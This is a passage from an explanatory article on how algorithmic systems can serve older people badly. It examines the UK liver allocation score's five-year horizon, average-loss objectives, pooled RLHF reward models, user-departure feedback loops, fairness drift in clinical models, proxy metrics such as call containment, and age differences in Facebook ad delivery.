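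Whether the remaining gap is unfair depends partly on whether the predictions are right. Older people with the same blood results may well die sooner, in which case giving them priority means treating the patients in most danger first. But according to the 2024 study, short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may make the predicted benefits inaccurate.

The study also estimated how ill patients had to be to get an offer. Older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer even if their UKELD was below 49, which is too low to join the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which doctors class as high urgency. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, had told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. The modelling shows a strong tendency in that direction but does not support so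 absolute a claim. It also calculated scores for patients from one unit instead of counting actual offers across the country. The American and Eurotransplant systems did not prioritise patients by age.

### What a longer horizon would change

A hypothetical example shows how the five-year limit can determine who gets a liver. A 65-year-old would live one year without a transplant and 12 years with one. A 35-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 30 years with one. These life expectancies are invented, and for simplicity each patient lives exactly that long. The gain within a horizon of H years is:

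gain = min(years with transplant, H) − min(years without transplant, H)

| Years counted | Gain for the 65-year-old | Gain for the 35-year-old | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 65-year-old |
| 10 | 9 | 7 | 65-year-old |
| 14 | 11 | 11 | Tie |
| 20 | 11 | 17 | 35-year-old |
| Whole lifetime | 11 | 27 | 35-year-old |

Doubling the horizon to ten years does not change the ranking. As long as both patients would outlive the horizon with a new liver, its length cancels out of the comparison. The 65-year-old then leads by two years, because that is the difference in how long the two patients would survive without a transplant. The lead shrinks only when the horizon exceeds 12 years, and it reverses after 14.

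Survival times vary between patients. Older recipients are more likely than younger ones to die between five and ten years after a transplant, so a ten-year horizon would probably help younger patients a little. But a large change would need predictions much further ahead, and these would be based on data from people who had their transplants long ago, when treatment was different.

Counting whole lifetimes has a serious drawback too. If the 35-year-old gets this liver, the 65-year-old will probably die within the year, whereas the 35-year-old had three years in which another liver might have become available. The score compares a transplant now with no transplant, but for someone who can wait, the alternative is often a transplant later. This is a good argument for treating the most urgent patients first, but it is weaker when waiting does lasting damage. Walmsley pointed out that people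 with PSC face a growing risk of bile duct and liver cancer.

### Fewer deaths on the waiting list

Allen, Taylor and colleagues reported in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years. Survival after joining the list improved, and survival after transplant was no worse. Death rates on the list also evened out between age groups as allocation shifted from younger to older patients.

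Access to livers can be very unequal here even when death rates are equal, so equal death rates do not show that patients are treated fairly. Younger patients survive longer on the list, so those with low scores may not die within the period that the statistics cover. Instead, they wait longer and become sicker, which death rates do not measure.

In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, a patient who received a transplant at 39 describes waiting more than three years and being too ill to work by the second year. Another, who received a transplant at 27, had considered suicide while waiting. The groups chose these accounts to make their case, so they illustrate what a long wait can involve but don't show how common such experiences are.

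Later monitoring makes the fall in deaths look less certain. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, groups patients by the year they joined the list. Depending on the year, 6% to 12% of adults who joined after the launch died or became too ill for a transplant within a year, compared with 10% to 11% before it. The worst year after the launch was slightly worse than any in the comparison period. The pandemic disrupted the scheme in 2020 and 2021, which complicates any comparison.

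The same report shows a sign of the shift between age groups. The median age of adults joining the list stayed between 54 and 56, but the age distribution of people receiving livers from brain-dead donors changed by more than chance would explain.

### The case for the score

Before using the score, the developers simulated how four rules would have distributed the livers of 629 donors among 1,287 people registered in 2013. The "need" rule gives a liver to whoever would die soonest without one, the "utility" rule to whoever would live longest with one, and the "benefit" rule to whoever would gain the most from one.

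| Rule | Died or became too ill | Total years of life expected |
|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

On these figures, choosing benefit over the existing system would save 45 people a year. That gain is not trivial, and it is hard to blame the developers for wanting it. The old system was not neutral between ages either. Death rates later evened out, which suggests that older patients had been dying more often. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* explains that the UK also judges its scheme by survival from the day a patient joins the list. This standard is demanding because a hospital cannot improve its results simply by choosing healthy patients for surgery.

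But the table also shows that predicting survival after transplant contributed little. Allocating livers by benefit led to the same number of deaths as allocating them by need, and added only 75 years of life, or 1.4%. A simpler rule could have produced most of the improvement. The UK also introduced both the new score and a national list in 2018, so comparing deaths before and after the launch cannot separate their effects. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that sharing livers nationally may itself have helped very ill patients in regions that had been poorly served.

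Defenders of the score answered its critics in letters to *The Lancet* in 2023. A reader's comment below the article by Narayanan and colleagues summarises two of them. Raj and colleagues stressed that the scheme had reduced deaths on the waiting list. Qu and Schmelzle argued that MELD, the American severity score that critics preferred, has its own problems with cancer patients. The reader adds that the old UK system also used a statistical formula, and objects to calling Cox regression "AI". Narayanan and colleagues use the term because the score comes from data-driven optimisation and is too complex for doctors or patients to calculate in their heads. The label makes little difference to the age effect, because a neural network trained on the same five-year outcome would have the same limitation.

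Researchers also disagree about how well anyone can predict survival after a transplant. The British Liver Trust tells patients that it is difficult, but *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, which proposes its own benefit score, maintains that doctors can do it accurately. If the Trust is right, that would be a reason to drop the prediction rather than extend its horizon, because a longer horizon would mean ranking patients by guesses about the distant future.

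### Patients with liver cancer

The score had a separate fault that affected people with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common type of liver cancer. Critics writing in *The Lancet* showed that, for two otherwise alike patients, it predicted longer survival without a transplant for the one with cancer, which made that patient's benefit from a transplant look smaller. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the score rarely allocated livers to patients with cancer in its first three years, excluding the months when it was suspended because of the pandemic.

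The likely cause is the use of separate models for patients with and without cancer. The 2021 technical paper shows that the cancer patients in the data were older, with a median age of 58 compared with 53, but their livers worked much better. Their median level of bilirubin, a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, was 21 micromoles per litre, compared with 57 in the other patients. Only 4% of them were in hospital, compared with 17%. These figures fit Narayanan and colleagues' suggestion that the cancer patients may have been healthier in other ways, but not that they may have been younger. Each model may have described its own patients reasonably well, but the scheme ranked people from both groups against each other.

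The models also included the year a patient joined the list. By convention, they treated everyone who joined after 2012 as if they had joined in the earliest year available, which was 2006 for most patients and 2009 for those with cancer. The statisticians later found that the baseline curve changed greatly with the year they chose, so this apparently minor setting could change a patient's place in the queue.

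In a reply to the critics, Raj and colleagues defended part of the result, arguing that young people with cancer often have stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This is a reasonable argument for giving some of them lower priority, but it does not explain why having cancer should lengthen a patient's life while waiting. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* proposes a score that uses a single model for both groups, which avoids comparing predictions from two separately fitted models.

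### Corrections from 2019 to 2023

A committee that had monitored the scheme from the start noticed how few offers were reaching cancer patients. In November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group set up a working group to re-estimate the models. The working group added data up to 2016, which raised the number of registrations to 8,393 and transplants to 6,261. It assigned new patients to the most recent period instead of the earliest, and kept only statistically significant factors. It also replaced the baseline curves for survival on the waiting list with simulated ones, based on other registries and clinical knowledge, because so few people had waited more than two years.

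The group compared 14 simulated versions of the scheme. It looked at deaths by type of liver disease, how often a cancer patient came top of the ranking, and total years of life. None of these measures compared age groups. The revised score went live on 4 October 2022, almost three years after the group formed, and still counted only five years. In April 2025 the patient groups were still asking whether the change had helped people with cancer.

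NHS Blood and Transplant made a smaller correction on 23 May 2023. After the monitoring committee had discussed it, the organisation set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer, even though this factor had been a statistically significant predictor of survival. It kept the weight for age, which was also a predictor.

Monitoring also revealed an ordinary software error. On 11 September 2019, an untested change went into the liver scheme alongside updates to the kidney and pancreas schemes, and it altered the number of patients who appeared as candidates for a liver. NHS Blood and Transplant removed the change eight days later, whereas re-estimating the models took years.

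### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant opened a formal review of the whole scheme, including its goals, and surveyed patients in spring 2025. The seven patient groups asked the organisation to reconsider the weight given to age and put more emphasis on years of life beyond the five-year cap. They acknowledged that fewer people were dying on the list, but wanted the scheme to also consider quality of life while waiting.

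The review committee presented draft recommendations in September. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to the draft, gives the main points:

- A needs-based score would replace the benefit score, and would include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD.
- The score would not use age as an "unadjusted variable".
- Patients with certain diagnoses would receive standard extra points.
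- Patients would be able to calculate their scores and appeal against their priority.

Moving to a needs-based score would not by itself remove the age gap. In the 2024 figures, predicted survival without a transplant accounted for 598 of the 624 days' difference, and the "need" rule in the developers' simulation used that same prediction. If the new score kept the prediction with age in it, older patients would keep most of their advantage. Ranking by UKELD would remove much of it, because the two age groups had the same median UKELD score. The recommendation on age may therefore matter more to younger patients than the change of goal, although the word "unadjusted" would allow age to be kept in some form.

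Past delays give patients some reason to doubt that change will come quickly. According to PSC Support, the draft acknowledged that NHS Blood and Transplant had not made some agreed adjustments after more than five years. The charity wanted these finished before or alongside the redesign. It also asked that, until the new system had proved fair, doctors keep control of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, because some centres had used these livers to help PSC patients whom the score ranked low.

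By November 2025, statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant were working out what effect the recommendations would have, according to its *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Doug Thorburn and the review committee had finished their work, and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Thorburn co-authored the paper by Allen and colleagues that reported the scheme's success, and Rowe co-authored the 2024 study that found the age gap.

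The old score remained in use well into 2026. In July, NHS Blood and Transplant's web page for clinicians, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, still described the benefit score as the current method, as did the research paper *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, published that month. By early December, neither a final report nor a start date for the replacement appeared to have been published.

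## Objectives that average over all users

A system can serve a group badly even if its developers measure every user's experience correctly. Training usually minimises the average loss over all users, where loss measures how badly the system serves a user. A small group contributes little to that average, so the system with the lowest average loss may still serve that group badly.

### Population share times loss

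If the users belong to K groups, the average loss is a weighted sum:

L(θ) = α₁R₁(θ) + α₂R₂(θ) + … + α_K R_K(θ)

Here θ stands for the system's settings, α_k is group k's share of the users, and R_k(θ) is the average loss within that group. If a group makes up 2% of users, cutting its loss by 49 points lowers the overall average by the same amount as cutting everyone else's loss by one point.

Suppose the helpline from earlier has an automated voice that speaks to every caller at the same speed. Ninety per cent of callers understand it best at 180 words per minute, and the other 10%, many of them older, at 120. Each caller's loss is the square of the difference between the voice's speed and their ideal speed, so the operator minimises:

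L(θ) = 0.9(θ − 180)² + 0.1(θ − 120)²

The minimum is at the weighted average of the two ideals, 0.9 × 180 + 0.1 × 120 = 174 words per minute.

| Words per minute | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0 | 3,600 | 360 |
| 174 | 36 | 2,916 | 324 |
| 165 | 225 | 2,025 | 405 |
| 150 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

At the best shared speed, the minority's loss is 81 times the majority's. This is the square of the ratio between the groups' sizes, (90/10)², and doesn't depend on how far apart their ideal speeds are. If the groups made up 99% and 1% of callers, the minority's loss would be 9,801 times the majority's.

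The table also shows why an operator might defend using the average. Slowing the voice from 174 to 150 words per minute would give both groups the same loss, but it would nearly triple the average loss and make calls worse for nine callers out of ten. Slowing it only to 165 raises the average loss by a quarter and cuts the minority's loss by almost a third.

Squared loss protects small groups fairly well because it penalises large misses heavily. If the operator measured loss by the absolute difference in speed, the best shared setting would be exactly 180, and the minority would have no influence on it. The conflict disappears if callers can choose their own speed, because averaging forces a compromise only when the groups have to share something, such as a setting or a model too simple to tell them apart.

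### One set of weights for every user

Many large recommender systems contain a shared setting of this kind. Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024), in *From Models to Systems*, describe the usual design, using job recommendations as their example. The system first narrows millions of items to a few hundred or thousand. Separate models then predict whether the user will view, click on or apply for each job, and the system ranks the jobs by a weighted sum:

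score = w₁ × P(view) + w₂ × P(click) + w₃ × P(apply)

Staff choose the weights by trial and error or automated search, and commonly use the same weights for every user. Setting different weights for different demographic groups could count as disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group.

Suppose one group of users likes browsing attractive jobs, while another wants jobs that fit its experience. Job A has a 30% chance of a click and a 2% chance of an application, and job B has a 10% chance of each. With equal weights on clicks and applications, which suit the browsers, A scores 0.16 and B scores 0.10. With weights of 0.2 on clicks and 0.8 on applications, which suit the other group, A scores 0.076 and B scores 0.10. If the browsers are the majority and the platform adopts their weights, the other group sees A first, even though B suits it better. The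 click and application predictions could both be accurate for both groups, so an audit of each model would find no fault.

Hsu and colleagues proved an upper bound on the difference in benefit between users who have the same features but belong to different groups. Part of the bound comes from the models' errors and disappears if the predictions are perfect. The rest depends on how far the shared weights are from each group's ideal weights, and better predictions do not reduce it. They also showed that if the initial narrowing leaves one group with worse items, no later choice of weights can fully make up for it.

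Their experiments used film ratings, clothing purchases, electronics purchases and a synthetic dataset. They divided the users 80/20, gave the two groups different simulated preferences, and began with models that were about equally accurate for both. They then compared three ways of finding shared weights: random trials, a search for the highest average benefit, and a search that also rewarded equality between the groups. For k groups with average benefits μ₁ to μ_k, they measured equality as:

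D = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) × Σ (μ_g / Σμ − 1/k)²

D is 1 when every group benefits equally and 0 when one group gets all the benefit. The search that rewarded equality had a significantly higher D than the other two methods on all four datasets. On the electronics data, its average benefit was slightly lower than with random trials. Small differences in D can matter to users, since even a 60/40 split of the benefit between two groups scores 0.96.

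The preferences were simulated, so these results show that shared weights can favour a majority, but not how much they do so on LinkedIn, where several of the researchers work.

### Preferences pooled in a reward model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learn partly from people's choices between answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each response a score r, so that:

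P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

Developers train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly on a reward model, which is itself trained on annotators' choices between responses. The reward model receives the prompt and the response but no information about who made the choice, so it scores responses on a single scale even when annotators disagree.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information "hidden context". They proved that, with unlimited data, the standard method ranks responses by their Borda count:

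BC(a) = the average of p(a, b) over all alternatives b

Here p(a, b) is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a to b. The Borda count is a long-established voting rule, so fitting a reward model to pooled choices is in effect a vote among the annotators.

"Distributional Preference Learning" gives the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose, using invented units, that these users make up 80% of the total and each lose one unit of benefit from seeing the information, while each low-income student gains 20. Mentioning the grant brings an average gain of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units per user, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out. The reward model therefore learns to score answers higher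 when they omit it.

This disadvantages the minority more than the squared loss in the helpline example, which depended on how far the voice was from each caller's ideal. A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average benefit from such comparisons alone, however many there are.

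Pooling users' preferences does less harm when users disagree to a similar degree about every response. If that variation is also reasonably well behaved, the reward model ranks responses in the same order as their average benefit to users. The risk is greatest on subjects where one group has far more at stake than the others. One advantage of ignoring the strength of preferences is that it stops a few people with extreme views from dominating the result.

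To detect the problem, the researchers proposed a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data, such as the annotator's identity, affects annotators' choices. They summarise this with r², the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explain.

The test used data in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. In one version of the model, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The method detected this conflict although the model had no label for it. However, the method does not identify who disagrees, and the test did not compare demographic groups.

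### Whose preferences the models reflect

It is often impossible to check which age groups a reward model represents. Public preference datasets rarely describe their raters in detail, according to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026). Professional workforces produce the data for the most popular language models, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists their demographics as an open question. *HPSv3* (2025), which models people's preferences among images, does report ages, and 88.95% of its annotators were between 18 and 40. That is close to the 90/10 split in the helpline example, although the imbalance matters only if older people would have chosen differently.

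The best evidence that groups of users sometimes prefer different models comes from *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), in which 23,404 people in Britain and the United States talked to two anonymous models at once and chose between them. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

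These shifts can occur even if old and young users want similar things. *The State of HUMAINE*, a June 2026 update from Prolific, which ran the comparison, reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the variation in individuals' judgements. Many models are so close in quality that a slight difference in a group's choices can move a model several places in the ranking. A developer who picks a chatbot from the overall ranking may therefore pick the wrong one for older users, but the typical older user might lose little.

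Other studies disagree about the effect of age, perhaps because they asked about different things:

- Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Those aged 51 to 60 found the responses 40.6% less helpful than those aged 18 to 30 did. Age made no consistent difference to ratings of toxicity or emotional awareness. The responses all concerned gender and came from a model without safety filtering.
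- For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the better of two actions in a series of scenarios. Their tendency to favour actions that showed a given trait was consistent across age groups, genders and nationalities.

Fewer studies have measured the reward models themselves. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open models on questions from US opinion surveys and compared the answers they rewarded with the answers that different groups gave. Some models matched the public much better than others, but the models tended to favour the same groups. When groups were ranked by how closely each model matched them, the average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.67 across all groups and 0.8 across age groups, where 1 means an identical order. The 0.8 is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks because the surveys used only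 four age bands. The models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education. Prompting a model to represent a particular group did not reliably improve the match.

Elle collected most of the data in 2024, and newer reward models may behave differently. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) tested more recent assistants, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, but compared countries and survey dates, not ages. It found that the assistants' answers matched public opinion poorly in most countries.

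Some disagreement between annotators is also just inconsistency. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Adding older annotators would not fix this inconsistency. But discarding all disagreement can make training less effective. Ali and colleagues reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more when they trained models on every rating instead of the majority's verdict.

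### How departures can widen the gap

Users who get poor service may leave. The developer then retrains the system on data from those who stay, so the group that left has even less weight in the average. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe this feedback loop with a simple equation:

users of group k next round = users this round × ν(R_k) + b_k

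ν is the retention rate, the fraction of users who stay, and it falls as the group's loss R_k rises. b_k is the number of new users from the group. The new totals determine each group's share α_k, and the developer uses these shares, through the data, to train the next model.

In an invented example, a service starts with 600 users whose ideal setting is 0 and 400 whose ideal setting is 1. A user's loss is the squared distance between the shared setting and their ideal, and the fraction of each group that leaves each round equals that loss. Sixty new users of the first kind and 40 of the second then join, and the developer resets the shared setting to minimise average loss.

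| Round | Majority users | Minority users | Minority share | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 400 | 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 564 | 296 | 34% | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 557 | 209 | 27% | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 576 | 138 | 19% | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 614 | 88 | 13% | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.11 |

After four rounds the minority's loss has more than doubled, although the minority still makes up 40% of new users. Average loss has more than halved because the people with the worst experience have left. An operator who watched only this average would think the service was improving. The fall in total users from 1,000 to about 700 would be a better warning.

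A gap can open even between groups that start out equal. Hashimoto and colleagues analysed two equally large groups with ideal settings of −1 and 1, squared loss and a retention rate of e^(−loss). A shared setting of 0 treats both alike, but the balance is unstable. If chance gives one group slightly more users, the setting moves towards that group's ideal, more of the other group leave, and the difference grows. The only other equilibria are settings that suit one group perfectly. The balance would be stable if users reacted weakly enough to poor service.

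They also simulated a classifier that started with similar, high accuracy for two groups of 1,000 users. In most runs, its accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds of retraining. In their illustrative run, that group had almost disappeared from the data after 500 rounds.

For their test with people, they trained text autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets, with different proportions of African-American English and Standard-American English. Each of 1,000 online workers copied ten tweets in one of the dialects with the help of one system, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers then put these answers into the equation above to simulate what would happen over time.

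### A remedy that needs no group labels

The remedy Hashimoto and colleagues proposed is distributionally robust optimisation. Instead of the ordinary average, the developer minimises:

E[max(loss − η, 0)²]

Training then ignores users whose loss is below the threshold η and gives extra weight to those far above it. Members of a badly served group will tend to be above the threshold, so the developer does not need to know who they are. With a suitable setting, based on a lower limit for the smallest group's share of users, the method guarantees an upper bound on every group's loss. A related method, the worst-group objective, improves the result for the worst-served group instead of the average.

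In the simulated classifier, the method kept accuracy at about 80%. In the autocomplete test, it raised median satisfaction in the African-American English group from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with only a slight decline for the other group.

The method's inventors acknowledge its limits. The people with the highest losses may not be a disadvantaged group, and corrupted data or deliberate attacks can look just like a badly served minority. The inventors consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans or admissions, where the groups it protects may differ from those that have faced discrimination.

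### Evidence on departures from live systems

Neither the simulations nor the autocomplete test shows that badly served groups leave. The workers in the test only said whether they would continue, and they were copying tweets they had been given. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated the later rounds because a full online experiment would have been too expensive. Hsu and colleagues also expect bad sessions to drive users away, but their experiments treat every session as independent. None of this work compares how fast different groups of real users leave a live service, so the feedback loop is plausible but its size in practice is unknown.

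How a group's numbers change also depends on why people leave and whether they can. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) extends the theory to systems that must satisfy a fairness metric in every round. In its examples, people stop using speaker verification because it makes mistakes, but stop applying for loans because the lender rejects them. Equalising error rates would therefore not necessarily equalise departures across groups of loan applicants. People who need a benefit payment or a liver transplant cannot easily go elsewhere, so a system may keep serving them poorly without losing users.

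### Fairness drift in clinical models

Gaps between groups can also change when no users leave. Medical practice, record-keeping and the mix of patients shift over time, and a model trained on old data may lose accuracy faster for one group than another. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this "fairness drift".

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for such bias in the records of 1,739,666 operations on US military veterans. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, and checked the models' performance by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They also tested versions recalibrated whenever predictions for the whole population became less reliable.

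For pneumonia, accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients. Recalibration improved accuracy for both groups without closing the gap. The accuracy gap between women and men also grew in all three original models. Recalibration brought that gap back to near its starting size for readmission, slowed its growth for death, and made no difference for pneumonia.

In the original pneumonia model, the match between predicted and actual risk worsened for men but stayed stable for women, so the gap between the sexes narrowed. Recalibration then helped men more than women, and left a wider gap in later years than leaving the model alone would have. Men accounted for 91% of the operations, so an update aimed at the whole population was mostly an update for men. The smaller gap would still be an odd reason to prefer the old model, because it came from worse predictions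 for men.

Davis and colleagues built these models for the study and tested them on past records, so the drift did not affect anyone's care. They did not compare age groups, but their results show that a check at launch is not enough and that routine updates can widen a gap as well as narrow it.

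## Clicks, speed and advertising cost as stand-ins for benefit

Companies record what users do, such as clicking, waiting or hanging up, and rarely ask whether the service helped them. They then train systems to encourage the behaviour that usually goes with satisfaction. But the same behaviour can mean different things in a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old.

### How behaviour becomes an objective

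A website or phone system logs events automatically, and developers turn the log into labels or rewards with a simple rule. A click counts as 1 and no click as 0. A news app might count an article as a success if the reader stays for a minute. A call centre might count a call as "contained" if it ends without reaching a human agent. These measures cost almost nothing to collect and cover every user, whereas a satisfaction survey covers only the few who answer. But each rule depends on an assumption about why users behave as they do, and that assumption may hold for one age group and fail for another, a problem known as label bias.

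Suppose a news app counts an article as a success if the reader stays for at least a minute, and two readers give up on an article after 200 words. One reads 240 words a minute and leaves after 50 seconds, which counts as a failure. The other reads 150 words a minute and leaves after 80 seconds, which counts as a success, so the app recommends more articles of the same kind. If a bank timed the same two people filling in a form and treated a faster time as better, the slow reader would look like the failure. Adjusting for each person's usual reading speed would stop the app from scoring the two readers differently, but a long stay could still show either interest or difficulty.

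Calls that end early are harder to interpret. In this invented example, an automated agent takes calls from 100 people in each of two age groups.

| What happened | Callers under 65 | Callers over 75 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent solved the problem | 70 | 45 |
| The agent passed the call to a person | 20 | 20 |
| The caller gave up | 10 | 35 |
| Calls counted as contained | 80 | 80 |

The containment rate is 80% for both groups, although the agent helped far fewer of the older callers. An operator who wants a higher rate can hide the option to speak to a person. Some callers will then solve the problem with the agent and others will give up, but both outcomes raise the rate equally. Counting a repeat call within a week as a failure would catch some of the callers who gave up, but not those who stop trying.

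### Bad objectives and scarce data

Older people may also get worse service because a system has learned from too few of them, which more data can fix. The Oracle Test described earlier, in which we assume the system predicts the label perfectly, helps distinguish this problem from a bad objective.

An automated phone agent has to decide when a caller has finished speaking, and a simple method is to wait for a fixed length of silence. A developer who minimises response time will shorten that wait. Suppose each pause in an older caller's sentence has a 15% chance of lasting longer than the wait, compared with 2% for a younger caller. The older caller then finishes a request with four pauses uninterrupted 52% of the time (0.85⁴), and the younger caller 92% of the time (0.98⁴). With eight pauses, which is plausible for someone reading out an account number, the figures are 27% and 85%.

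Recordings of more older speakers would not help here, because the rule depends on silence, not words. They might help if the system mishears the words. An operator can seldom tell from a complaint alone which problem occurred. The respondent to STAMMA's survey who repeated a tracking number about ten times could have met either one. The operator could find out by replaying the recordings with a longer wait. If the transcripts are then complete and correct, the original wait was too short. If the words are still wrong, the fault is in the speech recognition, and scarce data becomes a likely explanation.

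The cause of a gap between groups is harder to diagnose in recommendations. A service with few older users has less data about their tastes, but the shared weights that Hsu and colleagues analysed would favour the majority even if every prediction were perfect. Retraining on equal numbers of older and younger users would show how much of the gap comes from having less data on older users. Any remaining gap could come from the objective, or from one group's tastes being harder to predict.

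Companies may seldom run such tests. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue that developers evaluate general-purpose AI against an imagined typical adult, and that almost all existing rules on age-appropriate design protect children. They propose five factors that make harm from AI more likely or more severe, and find that four are elevated in people over 65, more than at any other stage of life. They have not measured whether older users are harmed more.

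### Requests for technical help

People who ask a search engine or chatbot for help have to describe the problem first. Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues (2026), in *Helping the Helper*, collected 57 real requests for help with phones and tablets from 27 people aged 60 to 87. The most common of the four faults they identified was missing context, such as which device or app the person was using. It appeared in 24 requests, while verbosity, the rarest fault, appeared in nine. Some people also used their own terms, such as "power going off" for a locked phone.

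The researchers then tested whether rewording helped, using 48 of the requests. When they entered the requests into Google as written, 35% led to a correct solution within the first 20 results. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, then asked up to three follow-up questions about each request. The researchers answered from the original conversations where they could, and the model rewrote the request as a search query. The success rate rose to 69%. With a smaller model, OS-Atlas, the rate stayed at 35%, so extra context was not enough without a competent rewrite.

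Human helpers also understood the rewritten requests better. The 48 adults, aged 19 to 47, understood 66% of the original requests and 94% of the rewritten ones, but the researchers showed them only rewrites already judged correct.

The study does not establish an age gap. It collected no requests from younger people, who may also forget to name the app, and 17 of the 27 participants joined through someone who had helped them with technology. The results do suggest that scarce training data was not the main obstacle for GPT-4o, which needed only three examples from the study to reword most requests correctly. The objective could matter more in a commercial product, where a developer who rewards an assistant for finishing in one turn discourages the follow-up questions that these users needed. However, the study did not test any product's objective.

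### Clickbait for older Facebook users

*Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023) measured how the adverts people see on Facebook differ by age. A browser extension recorded the adverts that 132 Americans saw on their computers over three months each, in 2021 and 2022, and the researchers sorted 32,587 of them by hand.

Participants particularly disliked four kinds of advert: clickbait, deceptive offers, products that Facebook appears to ban, and sensitive subjects such as loans and gambling. They disliked 44% to 50% of these, compared with 29% of neutral adverts. Problematic adverts made up 12% of what the average participant saw. The share was 5.1 percentage points higher for people born before 1980 than for younger people, after adjustment for sex, race and education.

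Advertisers caused some of the difference, because those behind clickbait and deceptive adverts included older age groups in their chosen audiences more often than other advertisers did. But about a fifth of all the adverts were open to every adult in the United States, so Facebook's delivery system chose who saw them. Among these adverts, the age gap was 7.7 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 13). Clickbait accounted for 4.1 of those points. The gap for deceptive adverts alone was too small to distinguish from chance.

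The "older" group had only 44 members and included people in their early forties, so the result may not describe pensioners. It also provides no evidence about phones. Still, it is direct evidence that a live system treated age groups differently, and advertisers' choice of audience cannot explain the difference. Scarce data is an unlikely cause, because having little data on older users would not obviously lead a system to pick clickbait for them. The delivery objective is a more plausible cause, but it combines predicted clicks with the money that advertisers offer, and Ali, Goetzen and colleagues had no budget data to separate the two.

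### Scam adverts and the people who click them

Meta, which owns Facebook, chooses adverts by auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The advert with the highest total value wins the space. A click can therefore raise the value of similar adverts in later auctions for the same person, whether that person clicked out of interest, out of confusion or by accident.

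Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* reported in November 2025 that Meta's staff had noticed this happening with fraud. Internal documents noted that users who click on scam adverts are likely to see more of them, because the system personalises adverts to their interests. In this feedback loop, the people most easily taken in become the most valuable audience for the next scam. The mechanism does not refer to age, but it would harm older people more if they clicked on such adverts more often. The clickbait study cannot show whether they do, because it measured what people saw and not what they clicked.

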